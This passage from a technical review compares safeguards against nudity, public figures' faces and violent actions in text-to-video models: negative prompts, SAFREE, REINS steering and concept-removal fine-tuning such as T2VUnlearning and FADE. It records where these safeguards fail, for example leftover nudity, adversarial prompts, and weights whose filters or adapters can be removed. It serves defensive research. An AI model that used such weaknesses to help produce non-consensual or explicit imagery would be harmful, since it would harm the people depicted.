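|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 57.1% | 36.0% | 32.4% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 61.8% | 46.4% | 35.1% |
| HunyuanVideo | 78.1% | 55.4% | 48.4% |

SAFREE suppressed more nudity on all three models, but nearly half of HunyuanVideo's frames still showed it. Ye and colleagues' own method, which fine-tunes the model, cut that rate to 12.7%. They argue that prompt-based methods have become less effective because current generators expand a short request into a long, detailed one. The CogVideoX-5B results fit this explanation, since negative prompts cut its nudity rate by 65% on short prompts about explicit artwork and by 25% on detailed ones, but on HunyuanVideo the pattern was reversed, with cuts of 19% on the short prompts and 29% on the detailed ones.

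SAFREE can also damage harmless content. With SAFREE, HunyuanVideo's score for producing the requested objects fell from 88.6 to 48.5, whereas a negative prompt raised it slightly. Ye and colleagues had to adapt SAFREE to HunyuanVideo themselves, so part of the damage may come from their adaptation. But *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) also reports that CogVideoX-2B's image quality fell from 0.55 to 0.45 when SAFREE suppressed ordinary objects. On the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, SAFREE lowered the rate of nudity only from 67.3% to 48.7%.

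Negative prompts also work better for some concepts than others. In the same tests on CogVideoX-2B, they reduced the score for churches from 59.7 to 24.1 but for golf balls only from 96.5 to 88.8.

A newer method, described in *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (Chen and Feng, 2026), combines prompt editing with steering during generation. It edits the prompt much as SAFREE does. At each step it also runs the transformer a third time, with a description of the unwanted concept, to estimate how the concept would come back, and then subtracts part of that estimate. Across five concepts on CogVideoX, including nudity, parachutes and Van Gogh's style, the method succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 44.4% for an earlier method, VideoEraser. The concept still appeared in about a quarter of the frames. The method requires no training,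 but the third run adds computing time.

### Steering with REINS

REINS, the steering method that Kundu and colleagues published in June 2026, needs a one-off calibration for each model. The researchers generate 500 clips from risky prompts, and a classifier labels each one safe or unsafe. They record the activations at every layer during the first half of the denoising steps. A layer holds one vector of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 numbers for each position in the latent. The researchers average these vectors over positions and steps to get a single vector per clip and layer.

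They then search for the direction u, a vector of length 1, along which the clips' vectors depend most strongly on the labels:

maximise uᵀAu, where A = RᵀHYYᵀHR

R contains the clips' vectors, Y contains the labels, and H subtracts the averages. With only two labels, the answer is simple. The direction runs from the average unsafe clip to the average safe one:

δ = (μ_safe − μ_unsafe) / ‖μ_safe − μ_unsafe‖

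The experiments used a slightly more elaborate version that blends up to six directions into one.

Each layer has its own direction, so the researchers also have to choose a layer. Deeper layers separate safe from unsafe clips more clearly, but too little computation remains after them for a change to have much effect. Early layers hold too little information about what the clip will show. The researchers try several layers and keep the one that gives the highest safety rate without much loss of quality. In most models, the best layer is about halfway through, such as layer 15 of 30 in Wan.

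To generate a clip, the program runs the model normally up to that layer and adds the direction to the activations at every position:

h̃ = h + λδ

The strength, λ, differs greatly between models. The program then rescales each channel of the activations to its original overall size, because otherwise the colours drift. It makes the same change in both the run with the user's prompt and the run with an empty prompt. It stops making the change after half the steps, once the layout and broad motion are mostly settled.

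Kundu and colleagues tested REINS on nine models and two benchmarks, SafeSora and SafeWatch-Bench. The table shows the safety rate before and after steering. The last column shows how often the steered clip won comparisons of visual quality, first on SafeSora and then on SafeWatch-Bench. A value of 50% means no difference.

| Model | SafeSora | SafeWatch-Bench | Visual quality wins |
|---|---|---|---|
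| CogVideoX-2B | 0.56 → 0.92 | 0.29 → 0.54 | 62% / 76% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.45 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.39 | 54% / 56% |
| Wan 2.1 (1.3B) | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.24 → 0.44 | 52% / 47% |
| Mochi 1 | 0.41 → 0.62 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 49% / 56% |
| Allegro | 0.51 → 0.65 | 0.32 → 0.43 | 26% / 46% |
| LTX-Video | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0.46 → 0.74 | 63% / 36% |
| CogVideoX-5B, from image | 0.47 → 0.70 | 0.08 → 0.30 | 20% / 59% |
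| LTX-Video, from image | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.06 → 0.58 | 12% / 38% |
| Wan 2.2 (5B), from image | 0.44 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.18 | 13% / 14% |

Steering raised every model's safety rate, by an average of 0.22 on SafeSora and 0.21 on SafeWatch-Bench, but it rarely made a model safe. After steering, the average safety rate on SafeWatch-Bench was 0.46, so more than half the clips were still unsafe.

Steering reduced visual quality mainly in models that start from an image. On SafeSora, steered clips won 51% of comparisons on average for the six text-to-video models but only 15% for the three image-to-video models. Perhaps the starting image already fixes much of the scene, so steering has to work against it. Steered clips did better on motion, with average win rates of 49% and 62% on the two benchmarks. All of these clips came from risky prompts, so the win rates don't measure how steering affects harmless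 requests.

On the adversarial prompts that Kundu and colleagues used against the prompt filter, steering raised the safety rate from 0.42 to 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the filter. This is good evidence that steering depends less on wording than the filter does. However, those prompts are older than REINS, so nobody wrote them to defeat it. Steering may have scored higher on the adversarial prompts than on the standard ones (0.72) because the adversarial prompts all ask for explicit content, while SafeSora covers 12 kinds of harm.

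Kundu and colleagues call REINS the first training-free safety method for video diffusion models, although Yoon and colleagues had tested SAFREE, another training-free method, on two video generators in 2024. Kundu and colleagues didn't compare the two. It isn't clear which method suppresses more unsafe content, because one set of results uses safety rates and the other uses nudity rates or shares of unsafe clips.

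### Who can switch the safeguards off

A hosted service can enforce all of these checks and improve them when they fail. Before OpenAI launched Sora in December 2024, outside testers in nine countries tried more than 15,000 generations. They found requests and uploads that got past the filters, which OpenAI then tightened. In OpenAI's own test on about 200 prohibited requests for nudity or suggestive content, the input checks stopped 97.25%. Adding the output checks raised this to 97.59%, a difference of about one clip. Output filters seem to matter most when the prompt filter is weak, as Pika's was.

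Live generation makes output checks harder because the user sees each frame as soon as the model produces it. In *Moderation in Real Time*, McDowell (2026) describes how Runway plans to check the request first, then send frames to a fast classifier during streaming and stop the stream if it finds a violation. The classifier is a LoRA adapter on one of Google's open-weight language models, and a review takes less than half a second on average. Runway then checks the whole clip before the user can download or share it, since frames that look fine separately may be harmful in sequence. In Runway's tests, the request check caught the worst content, but borderline requests sometimes produced a glimpse of nudity before the stream stopped.

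According to Runway's *Why is my input getting content moderated?*, support staff cannot disable the moderation checks for any account, project or topic. Runway also suspends users who repeatedly break its rules, so it is risky to keep rewording a prompt to get past the checks.

Someone who downloads a model can leave out all of these safeguards, including SAFREE and REINS. A good test score with filters can therefore be a poor predictor of misuse after release. Stable Video Diffusion produced almost no pornography in Miao and colleagues' test, but it had the largest share of sexual hits in the Reddit count of November 2025. The count was crude, and some users may have re-tuned the model, so missing filters are probably only part of the explanation.

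Filters that ship with a downloaded model are still useful to people who leave them on, because a generator can produce sexual content that nobody asked for. OpenAI tested Sora for such "unintended racy content" and used GPT-4 to write extra test prompts because real examples were scarce. A film studio or school that installs a model for its staff has good reason to block such clips. The filter needs to be on by default and raise few false alarms, or these users will turn it off. It doesn't have to withstand a determined attack.

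Websites and apps that run an open model for others benefit more from filters and steering. Their users can send requests but have no access to the weights, so the site can enforce filters as Runway does. It could also add steering. For the small Wan 2.1, the whole REINS procedure, including the tests, took less than 24 hours on one graphics card. Under Runway's *Content Moderation System*, a developer whose app passes on too many blocked requests loses access, and Runway advises developers to screen requests themselves. A site that runs its own copy of Wan or HunyuanVideo has no supplier checking its requests or requiring it to add these protections.

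## How does fine-tuning remove a concept, and how much does it suppress?

Unlike filters and steering, concept removal builds the safeguard into the model itself. It also takes far less computing time than retraining on clean data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stability AI used 150,000 hours of graphics-card time to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images. Removing one concept from a finished model takes minutes or hours on a single card.

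### Changing only the text encoder

In an early attempt to remove concepts from video models, Liu and Tan (2025) changed only the text encoder (*Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models*). The video generator LaVie uses the same text encoder as the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they could train the encoder on images and then transfer it to LaVie.

Liu and Tan used Stable Diffusion to make four pictures of the unwanted concept. They then adjusted the encoder to make the model's noise estimate for these pictures less accurate when the prompt named the concept, whereas ordinary training makes the estimate more accurate. After five passes, they put the encoder into LaVie. The procedure took about 100 seconds on a gaming graphics card.

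A prompt for Snoopy then produced the shadow of a wolf, and a prompt for Elon Musk in a space suit produced a man without Musk's features. But the method also damaged related concepts. After Liu and Tan removed the Eiffel Tower, a prompt for the Tokyo Tower produced an ordinary building, although videos of a polar bear in Times Square and a jungle river looked much as before. They judged these results from example clips and reported no success rates because they knew of no suitable measure. A user could also easily undo the safeguard by restoring the original encoder, which is public as part of Stable Diffusion.

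### Turning a negative prompt into training

Ye and colleagues changed the video network instead. Their method, T2VUnlearning, adapts one that Gandikota and colleagues had developed for images. The aim is a new model that generates a video x less often the better x fits the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

P(x) is the probability that the original model generates x, P(c|x) is the probability that x shows the concept, and η is the strength of the removal. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two videos, one with a 90% probability of showing the concept and the other with 1%. The new model should generate the second video 90 times as often as the first with η = 1, and 729,000 times as often with η = 3.

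Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole video. But a diffusion model only needs to know in which direction the probability rises, which is the gradient (∇) of its logarithm. Taking logarithms and gradients gives:

∇ log P_new(x) = ∇ log P(x) − η ∇ log P(c|x)

By Bayes' theorem, P(c|x) = P(x|c) · P(c) / P(x). P(c) does not depend on x, so it drops out of the gradient:

∇ log P_new(x) = ∇ log P(x) − η [∇ log P(x|c) − ∇ log P(x)]

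From here on, x stands for a noisy latent. At any given noise level, the gradient equals the model's noise estimate multiplied by a negative constant, so the same equation holds for noise estimates. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo predict a velocity, which combines noise and video. For HunyuanVideo, v = (ε̂ − x) / (1 − t), so the velocity is a multiple of the noise estimate plus a term that is the same with or without the prompt. The two estimates enter the equation with weights of 1 + η and −η. These add up to 1, so the extra term comes through unchanged, and the equation holds for velocities too:

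v_neg = v(x) − η [v(x,c) − v(x)]

Here v(x) is the original model's estimate with an empty prompt, and v(x,c) is its estimate when the prompt names the concept. Suppose that at one position in the latent, v(x) is 0.2 and v(x,c) is 0.5, so naming the concept raises the estimate by 0.3. With η = 3, the target is 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7. A positive η trains the model to move away from the concept, whereas with η = 0 the target would be 0.2 and the model would learn to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.

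This is the formula for a negative prompt, with an empty request and the concept as the thing to avoid. The difference is that the subtraction happens during training. A frozen copy of the original model supplies v_neg, and the new model learns to give that answer by itself:

L_unlearn = E ‖v_neg − v_new(x,c)‖²

Fine-tuning leaves no negative prompt for a user to delete. The developer doesn't need to collect explicit footage, because the original model supplies the training examples. The program uses the model to partly denoise noise, then trains on the result. Training took Ye and colleagues about two hours per concept on one data-centre graphics card for CogVideoX-2B and HunyuanVideo, and about four for CogVideoX-5B.

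Which weights to train depends on the concept and the model's architecture. Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion by changing only the layers that read the prompt, with little effect on other artists' styles. To remove nudity, they had to change the other layers, because a model can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo process the prompt and the video together in the same layers, so Ye and colleagues inserted a small adapter after each of these layers to correct only the video part.

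*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) found that every method it tested on video models left the model able to generate some of the removed concept. Gandikota and colleagues were therefore too optimistic when they wrote that their removal was permanent and that even users with the weights could not get around it. Anyone can also restore the original model by taking out T2VUnlearning's adapters.

### Three additions to the basic method

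The basic method works poorly on video models because it removes a concept too narrowly. Ye and colleagues found that a model trained to forget "beagle dog" could still generate an accurate beagle when the prompt described one running on a grassy lawn. Training on clips of the bare concept doesn't cover the clips that longer prompts produce. Generators usually lengthen short requests, so this gap affects most of them. Ye and colleagues therefore had a language model write varied, detailed prompts about the concept and generated the training clips from those.

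But a model that trains on beagles running across lawns may forget lawns as well. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues work out where the concept is in each clip. Inside the transformer, attention scores show how strongly each position in the video responds to each word of the prompt. They average the scores for the concept's words and keep the positions above a threshold. This gives a mask M, which is 1 where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere. They then add a penalty:

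L_loc = average over layers of ‖o ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

Here o is an adapter's correction and ⊙ multiplies position by position, so the penalty applies only to corrections outside the concept's region. It discourages these corrections during training but doesn't forbid them.

Removing one concept also damaged related ones. A model that forgot beagles became worse at other animals, and HunyuanVideo lost ground on a wide range of subjects. Ye and colleagues therefore choose a related concept to preserve and train the new model to match the original on it:

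L_pre = E ‖v_new(x,c_pre) − v(x,c_pre)‖²

When removing nudity they preserve "person", and when removing one face they preserve another. The full training goal combines all three parts:

L = L_unlearn + α · L_loc + β · L_pre

For HunyuanVideo, Ye and colleagues set both α and β to 5. For CogVideoX, they set α to 1 and β to 0, so the CogVideoX models had no protection for related concepts.

### How much nudity remains

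Ye and colleagues tested the method on long, detailed descriptions of nudity and on short prompts for explicit artwork. The table compares the method's nudity rates with those of negative prompts and SAFREE.

| Model | Prompts | No safeguard | Negative prompt | SAFREE | Fine-tuning | Cut by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Detailed | 57.1% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 19.7% | 65.4% |
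| CogVideoX-5B | Detailed | 61.8% | 46.4% | 35.1% | 16.5% | 73.3% |
| HunyuanVideo | Detailed | 78.1% | 55.4% | 48.4% | 12.7% | 83.7% |
| CogVideoX-2B | Short | 30.3% | 11.8% | 14.2% | 7.0% | 77.0% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Short | 42.5% | 14.9% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 93.6% |
| HunyuanVideo | Short | 69.9% | 56.7% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 70.4% |

Fine-tuning left the least nudity in all six comparisons. Ye and colleagues summarise this as removing "over 76%" of nudity, which fits an average rather than a minimum, since three of the six cuts are smaller than that. The mean of the six cuts is 77.2%. Alternatively, the six nudity rates add up to 339.6 before fine-tuning and 79.4 after it, a cut of 76.6%.

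The test was fairly small, with 50 detailed prompts for HunyuanVideo and 49 frames per prompt. Frames from the same clip look alike, so the 12.7% is based on 50 clips and amounts to about six clips' worth of nudity. A language model wrote these test prompts in much the same way as the training prompts, which probably helped. On the short prompts, which came from earlier research, HunyuanVideo did worse, but both CogVideoX models did better. On sexual requests that people had written for the SafeSora benchmark, fine-tuning removed over 80% of the most explicit detections on HunyuanVideo.

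Three other teams have since tested T2VUnlearning while presenting their own methods. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a fall from 68.1% to 10.9% on HunyuanVideo, the same proportional drop that Ye and colleagues had found, and from 28.3% to 2.9% on CogVideoX-5B. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, the rate on CogVideoX-2B fell from 56.1% to 19.6%, almost exactly the original result. The rate also fell from 67.3% to 18.6% on the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, which Ye and colleagues hadn't tried.

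In *CleanVideo*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results on HunyuanVideo. Nudity fell by only 39% on adversarial prompts (from 61.6% to 37.3%) and 34% on SafeSora (from 26.8% to 17.8%). Their cuts on the two CogVideoX models ranged from 63% to 82%, so the disagreement is mainly about HunyuanVideo. Scoring whole clips instead of single frames can't easily explain the gap, because they did that for CogVideoX too. Perhaps they trained the HunyuanVideo version differently. The two confirmations are more convincing than this one poor result, because a team with a rival method has little reason to work at getting the best out of an older one.

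Even the good results leave a lot of nudity for a method meant as a safeguard. In Ye and colleagues' own tests, between an eighth and a fifth of frames generated from detailed prompts still showed nudity.

### The cost of stronger removal

A developer can suppress more nudity by raising η, but this makes the model worse at other things. The table shows several versions of HunyuanVideo. The object score measures how reliably a model produces the ordinary objects a prompt asks for.

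| Version of HunyuanVideo | Nudity rate | Object score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.1% | 88.6 |
| η = 1 | 37.9% | not reported |
| η = 3 | 12.7% | 87.0 |
| η = 7 | 1.2% | 73.5 |
| η = 3, without varied prompts | 50.7% | 86.2 |
| η = 3, without the mask | 0.5% | 81.8 |
| η = 3, without the preserved concept | 8.4% | 68.4 |

At η = 3 the model kept almost all of its ability to produce objects. Raising η to 7 nearly eliminated nudity but reduced that ability by another 13.5 points. Ye and colleagues chose η = 3 for nudity and 5 for faces on HunyuanVideo, and 7 for everything on CogVideoX.

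Varied prompts made the biggest difference to suppression. Without them, fine-tuning left nudity at 50.7%, slightly higher than the prompt-editing method SAFREE did. Fine-tuning's advantage over prompt editing on this model therefore seems to come mostly from the variety of prompts, and only a little from changing the network. A concept with many visual forms would presumably need even more varied prompts.

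Surprisingly, the version without the mask had both less nudity and a better object score than the version with η = 7. A developer who wants almost no nudity might therefore do better to drop the mask than to raise the strength. Ye and colleagues keep the mask because ordinary scenes looked worse without it, which an object score may not capture.

Preserving a concept related to the removed one also protected unrelated concepts. Training the model to preserve "person" raised the score for objects from 68.4 to 87.0. Ye and colleagues reported the object score after nudity removal only for HunyuanVideo. Wang and colleagues measured it on both models and found that it fell from 83.9 to 77.3 on HunyuanVideo and from 79.9 to 52.0 on CogVideoX-5B. The larger drop on CogVideoX may be because it had no preserved concept. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* reports that image quality also fell on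 the smaller CogVideoX, from 0.47 to 0.38, but hardly changed on Wan 2.2.

Removing objects from CogVideoX-2B caused similar damage. Ye and colleagues removed ten kinds of object, such as churches, golf balls and parachutes, one at a time, and used an image classifier to identify what each frame showed. On average, the share of frames in which the classifier recognised the removed object fell from 78.4% to 7.6%. For the other nine objects, it fell from 78.4% to 54.0%. SAFREE did about as much damage to the other objects (53.5%) but left the removed object recognisable in 38.3% of frames. Negative prompts did less damage to the other objects (65.4%) but left the removed object recognisable in 51.4% of frames.

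The averages hide large differences between concepts. After Ye and colleagues removed garbage trucks, the classifier never identified one, but it recognised the other objects in only 42.0% of frames. When they tried to remove churches, "church" was still the classifier's top prediction in 18% of frames and among its top five in 60%, so many of the buildings probably still looked rather like churches. On Wan 2.2, the same method reduced golf balls from 100% of frames to 0.8%, parachutes from 89.6% to 57.0%, and gas pumps only from 79.8% to 71.8%. A good result for nudity therefore doesn't guarantee that the method will work for a weapon or a political symbol.

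These scores might miss some damage. Liao and colleagues point out that changed weights affect every request, so a model could learn to associate beaches with nudity and spoil harmless beach scenes. The mask should reduce that risk. But Ye and colleagues' scores after nudity removal cover only ordinary objects and whether a subject keeps its appearance from frame to frame, not harmless scenes close to nudity, where mistakes are most likely.

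Newer methods try to reduce the damage. *EraseAnything++* (2026) adjusts the training steps to balance removal and preservation. Wang and colleagues' method identifies internal features that respond to the concept and steers the clip away from the concept only where those features are active. On CogVideoX-5B, it left 2.6% nudity and an object score of 77.8, compared with 2.9% and 52.0 for T2VUnlearning. However, it works during generation, so a user can leave it out as easily as SAFREE.

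### Removing the faces of public figures

The same training can remove a named person's likeness from a model. Ye and colleagues tested this with Angela Merkel, Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Queen Elizabeth, removing one person at a time. They used a face-recognition network to score how closely the generated faces matched the real person, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated faces score around 0. The table gives averages over the five removals.

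| Model | Before removal | Removed person | Other four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The likeness of the removed person fell by 58–70%. The other four people also became less recognisable, by 27% on CogVideoX-2B, 34% on CogVideoX-5B and 8% on HunyuanVideo. HunyuanVideo was the only model trained to preserve another face, and that face was one of the four. Faces resemble one another more than objects such as a church and a golf ball do, so it is harder to change one face without affecting others.

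The results for Biden show both kinds of failure. Removing him from CogVideoX-5B reduced his score to 0.08, but the average for the other four fell from 0.40 to 0.15, so fine-tuning had largely removed them too. On HunyuanVideo, the other four were nearly unaffected, but Biden's score fell only from 0.40 to 0.30.

It isn't clear how low the score has to be before people stop recognising someone. Ye and colleagues don't give a threshold, and CogVideoX-2B produced weak likenesses to begin with. Results also vary by model. On Wan 2.2, the average score in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* fell from 0.50 to 0.02, which suggests nearly complete removal, although the score for Obama was still 0.24.

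### Why this can't protect a person in a photograph

Removing a face breaks the link between a name in the prompt and the appearance the model learned in training. That may help a president whose face appears often in the training data. The model has learned no such link for most private people, and a user can supply their photograph instead.

Several systems are designed to take a face from outside the model. *Slot-ID* (2026) describes one built on Wan, in which a small added module converts a portrait and a short reference clip into vectors and attaches them to the encoded prompt. The video network then processes the person's appearance in the same way as the words. Wan's weights stay frozen, so they never need to contain the face. Some systems train briefly on each new person. Others don't need to, and *Identity-Preserving Text-to-Video Generation via Training-Free Prompt, Image, and Guidance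 Enhancement* (2025) presents one that requires no extra training at all. These tools have ordinary uses, such as keeping an actor's face consistent between scenes.

A developer could try to block particular faces in the image encoder, which turns an input photograph into a vector that the generator uses to draw a new portrait. *IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) does this for image generators. It uses a face-swapping program to replace the person in the photograph and finds which entries of the vector change most. It then trains the encoder to shift those entries whenever the photograph shows that person, while keeping the encoder's output for everyone else the same.

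When one person was blocked, the similarity between the generated face and the photograph fell to 0.01 for the picture used in training and 0.15 for other pictures of the same person. For people who weren't blocked, it stayed at 0.55. The results with five blocked people were nearly as good. These results are better than T2VUnlearning's on CogVideoX, where removing one face often damaged others, though the two tests used different generators and measures.

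But the method works like an opt-out list. The developer needs a picture of each person in advance, and the training deliberately keeps everyone else easy to reproduce. A teenager whose classmates misuse a school photograph is unlikely to have asked the developer beforehand to block their face. Five names also cover very little of a population, and each addition would need more training. Shi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the altered encoder fits into other generators without further training, but for the same reason, someone with the files could put the original encoder back.

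*PIU* (2026), which removes identities from an image generator that works from face data instead of text, describes this problem as largely unexplored.

Removing nudity would protect private people better than removing faces, because a model that can't produce a naked body can't produce one with anyone's face. But Ye and colleagues tested nudity removal only on models that start from text, so their results don't show how much nudity would remain when a user supplies a photograph.

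## Can removal cover motion, several concepts and harmful combinations?

Ye and colleagues removed one concept at a time, each visible in a single frame, such as a naked body, a face or a church. But a developer may want to remove many concepts from the same model. Some harms are actions, such as stabbing, and others arise only when harmless things appear together in a certain way. Several methods from 2026 try to cover these cases.

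### Removing several concepts at once

The most obvious way to remove several concepts is to train one LoRA adapter on all of them. *FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the small Wan 2.1 with 16 concepts: ten kinds of object, five painters' styles and nudity. The objects almost disappeared, but the model also lost much of its ability to make ordinary videos.

Their own method, FADE, has two stages. The first directly edits the layers that read the prompt. Each of these layers multiplies the prompt's vectors by a matrix W, and FADE replaces W with the matrix W′ that minimises, in simplified form:

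Σ ‖W′cᵢ − W aᵢ‖² + Σ ‖W′pⱼ − W pⱼ‖² + r ‖W′ − W‖²

Here cᵢ is the vector for an unwanted concept, aᵢ the vector for its substitute, pⱼ the vector for something the model should keep, and r a constant. The first term makes the layer treat the unwanted concept like its substitute, and the other two limit changes to everything else. This problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes about a minute for all 16 concepts. But the edit treats every frame alike and, on its own, leaves the concepts largely visible.

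The second stage trains a separate adapter for each concept. The adapter adds this correction to a layer with input x:

Δ = B₀A₀x + B₁(φ(f, t) ⊙ A₁x)

The first part is the same throughout the clip. In the second part, a network φ with only 290 parameters sets the strength for each frame f and denoising step t. Training puts extra weight on the frames where the concept remains strongest. It also includes prompts about the other 15 concepts, which the adapter must not affect. When someone requests a clip, the program compares the prompt with each concept's name and switches on only the adapters whose concepts match.

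The table shows how clearly a classifier recognised the removed objects, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how much clips made from harmless prompts differ statistically from a reference set. Lower is better in both columns.

| Version of Wan 2.1 | Removed objects | FVD, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.8 | 147.3 |
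| T2VUnlearning | 65.7 | 215.8 |
| SAFREE | 52.6 | 213.1 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5 | 203.4 |
| FADE | 4.9 | 158.8 |
| FADE, without the direct edit | 17.1 | 225.0 |
| FADE, same strength in every frame | 4.2 | 182.6 |
| One adapter for all 16 concepts | 1.8 | 729.1 |

Of the four methods, FADE removed the objects most thoroughly and did the least damage. Varying the strength by frame didn't lower the average, but it reduced the damage and made objects less likely to reappear in isolated frames. T2VUnlearning may have done poorly partly because Ye and colleagues designed it for one concept at a time.

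Removing more concepts made the results only slightly worse. As the number of removed objects rose from one to ten, the recognition score rose from 3.1 to 4.9 and the FVD from 151.2 to 158.8. Li and colleagues also removed 30 celebrities at once. A detector then recognised 6.4% of them, while its rate for ten other celebrities fell only from 90.8% to 86.1%. By comparison, T2VUnlearning weakened the likeness of other people by about a third after removing just one face from CogVideoX-5B, although that test used a different measure.

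The damage was greater on more capable models. FVD rose by 7.8% on the small Wan 2.1, 13.6% on the 14-billion-parameter version and 17.2% on HunyuanVideo 1.5.

For nudity, the share of flagged frames on the small Wan 2.1 fell from 84% to 19%, compared with 42% for VideoEraser. The starting figure is suspiciously high because *EraseAnything++* reports only 605 exposed body parts, including feet and armpits, in images that FLUX.1 generated from the same 4,703 prompts. Li and colleagues may have set their detector to flag much more, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

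The adapters are separate from the model and take up about 1.15 megabytes each. Someone who runs the model at home can omit them, which leaves only the direct edit in place.

### Removing an action

A single frame may not distinguish a punch from a wave, so Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, looked for the part of Wan 2.1 that controls actions. Blanking out the verb in the layers that process the prompt weakened five of six actions. Collapsing the codes that mark frame order stopped nearly all motion, including the camera's. Those prompt-processing layers are therefore a better place to remove one action.

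However, fine-tuning those layers didn't work well. When Liu and Zhang applied the method of Gandikota and colleagues, the training error fell by about 97%, but only three of the six actions became weaker. They suspect that a trace of the action survives and the generator amplifies it, because the generator exaggerates the prompt's effect at each step.

Their method, MUTE, subtracts the action before this amplification. At each step, the program runs the transformer with the prompt c and again with a version c̃ in which an average vector replaces the verb. The difference estimates the verb's contribution:

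d = v(x, c) − v(x, c̃)

v_new = v(x, c) − α · M ⊙ d

M is the size of d at each position divided by its largest value, so the correction is strongest where the action takes place. Liu and Zhang set the strength α to 5. The extra run makes generation about 47% slower.

MUTE was tested on 20 actions, most of them violent, and each clip was scored on how well it matched the action. On Wan 2.1, MUTE lowered the score by 1.24 on average, compared with 1.09 for VideoEraser and 0.50 for T2VUnlearning. On CogVideoX-2B, the average fell only from 0.90 to 0.61, and the score rose for six of the 20 actions, including shooting, which went from 2.03 to 3.00.

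The score is also a doubtful measure of selective removal. In a test on five actions, MUTE lowered it by 1.84, but a random correction of the same size lowered it by 1.19. Almost two-thirds of the effect might therefore come from disturbing the clip in any way. The human evaluation is more convincing. Seventeen volunteers compared MUTE with VideoEraser without knowing which method made each clip. They preferred MUTE's suppression in 58% of judgements and VideoEraser's in 12%. For visual quality, the shares were 82% and 8%. But VideoEraser is a weak baseline here because it tends to stop all movement. On Open-Sora 2, it cut the share of clips with real motion from 57.6% to 19.4%, according to *EraseAnything++*.

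MUTE also changes much more than the action. On Wan 2.1, the structural similarity between the original and edited clips averaged 0.31 (1 means identical), although removing an action has to change the clip somewhat. MUTE does nothing unless the prompt contains the target verb, so it can miss a stabbing described in other words. It would presumably also apply its correction for "shoot" to a prompt about shooting a basketball.

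### Limiting the damage to everything else

One way to limit the damage is to choose more carefully where to intervene. CLEAR, the method in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, leaves the video network unchanged and edits one layer of the text encoder. It attaches a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the layer's activations h as a long list of features f, most of them zero. CLEAR compares prompts that contain the concept with similar prompts that don't. A feature that is inactive in the second group gets a weight m near 1, and a feature that is strongly active there gets a weight near 0. The program then subtracts the features specific to the concept:

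h′ = h − γ · D(f ⊙ m)

D converts features back into activations, and γ sets the strength. During training, CLEAR also searches for the layer where the concept's own features stand out most from the shared ones. It selected layer 2 for springer spaniels, layer 6 for parachutes and layer 18 for nudity.

On the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, CLEAR reduced the nudity rate from 67.3% to 11.1%, compared with 18.6% for T2VUnlearning. For ten kinds of object, CLEAR reduced the average rate from 61.8% to 12.8%, compared with 24.5% for T2VUnlearning. Image quality barely changed, but after nudity removal the score for how well clips matched their prompts fell from 0.231 to 0.175, compared with 0.217 for T2VUnlearning. Some drop is natural when the prompt asks for nudity. But at a higher strength, the nudity rate fell to 3.2% and the match score to 0.093, so the clips probably had little to do with the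 prompt. CLEAR also seems sensitive to its settings, since the paper gives nudity rates of both 10.9% and 32.9% for layer 18.

*EraseAnything++* instead changes how training balances removal and preservation. Ye and colleagues fixed that balance in advance, but here it changes at every training step. Let gₑ be the change in the weights that improves removal fastest, and gₚ the change that improves preservation fastest. The method moves the weights in the direction:

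d = gₑ + λgₚ, with λ = max(0, (−gₚ·gₑ − ε) / ‖gₚ‖²)

If the two goals don't conflict, λ is zero and training follows gₑ. If they do, the method adds enough of gₚ to keep the harm to preservation within a tolerance ε. Suppose a model had only two weights, with gₑ = (3, −2), gₚ = (0, 1) and ε = 0.5. Following gₑ alone would harm preservation by 2. The formula gives λ = 1.5 and d = (3, −0.5), which keeps all the progress in the first weight and limits the harm to 0.5. For a real model, computing both directions separately would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates λ from how the preservation error changes during training.

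On Open-Sora 2, EraseAnything++ suppressed about as much nudity as T2VUnlearning but preserved more of the model's other abilities. The remaining nudity was 17.3% on detailed prompts, compared with 19.7% for T2VUnlearning, and 8.0% on short ones, compared with 7.0%. When the researchers removed one kind of object at a time, a classifier's recognition rate for the other nine fell from 78.4% to 76.5% with EraseAnything++ and to 54.0% with T2VUnlearning. The share of clips with real motion fell from 57.6% to 55.8% with EraseAnything++ and to 44.7% with T2VUnlearning.

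The tests also covered five broader categories of harm, with GPT-4o scoring how toxic the clips were. The score for pornography fell by 73%, from 88.6 to 23.9, but the score for terrorism fell by only 29%, from 53.8 to 38.5. Terrorism may be harder to remove because no single object or action defines it.

### Harm that lies in a combination

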